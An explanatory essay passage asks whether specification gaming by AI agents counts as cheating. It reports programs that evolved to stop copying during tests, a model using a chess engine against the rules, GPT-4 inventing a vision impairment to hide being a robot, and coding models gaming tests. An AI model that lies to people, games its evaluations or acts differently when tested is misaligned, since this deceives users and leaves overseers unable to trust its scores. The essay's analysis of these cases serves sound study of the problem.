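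The comparison also shows why it is wrong to call the older agents cheats. A speedrunner knows the intended route and chooses another. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* describes learning a board game without ever having played any game. A friend tells you which moves are valid, but not what they mean or how the scoring works, and you improve only by losing thousands of times. Most reinforcement learning works like this, and an agent trained this way couldn't break the spirit of the game on purpose.

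Behaviour can look cunning without any intent behind it. In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues studied simple computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. They tested each mutant separately and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway, because some programs had evolved to detect the test and stop copying while it lasted, which Dharna and colleagues describe as playing dead. Selection is enough to explain this, since the programs that paused during the test survived.

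Irpan admits to imagining deep reinforcement learning as a demon that deliberately misinterprets the reward, and calls this "a bit ridiculous" but productive. Imagining an opponent may well help an engineer find faults, as long as nobody mistakes it for an explanation of the system's behavior.

The word is sometimes accurate for language models. Hoang distinguishes between failing to infer an unstated rule and knowingly breaking one, and suggests that a test should make the two easy to tell apart. Astra stopped using a chess engine when it was given a definition of "your own ability", which makes it more plausible that it had misunderstood the rule before. This isn't proof, because Astra may have already inferred the rule and the definition may have made it harder to ignore.

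An early safety test of GPT-4 produced clearer evidence of deliberate deception. Researchers suggested that GPT-4 hire a worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote privately that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment. The researchers had arranged much of the situation, but according to Dharna and colleagues, the model chose to lie.

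The view that "cheating" is only a human label therefore fits the boat and the falling towers, but it is harder to defend when a model states a rule, breaks it and hides the violation. The view would be stronger if most apparent cheating disappeared once the instructions were clear. So far, clearer instructions have nearly eliminated some exploits but had less effect on others.

A score overstates a model's ability by the same amount whether the model misunderstood the task or knowingly broke the rules. Reiter quotes a paper on coding tests that describes models as "effectively cheating their way to success", but the tests would be just as misleading if the models had misunderstood the task. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding, while a model that knowingly breaks a rule needs different training or closer supervision.
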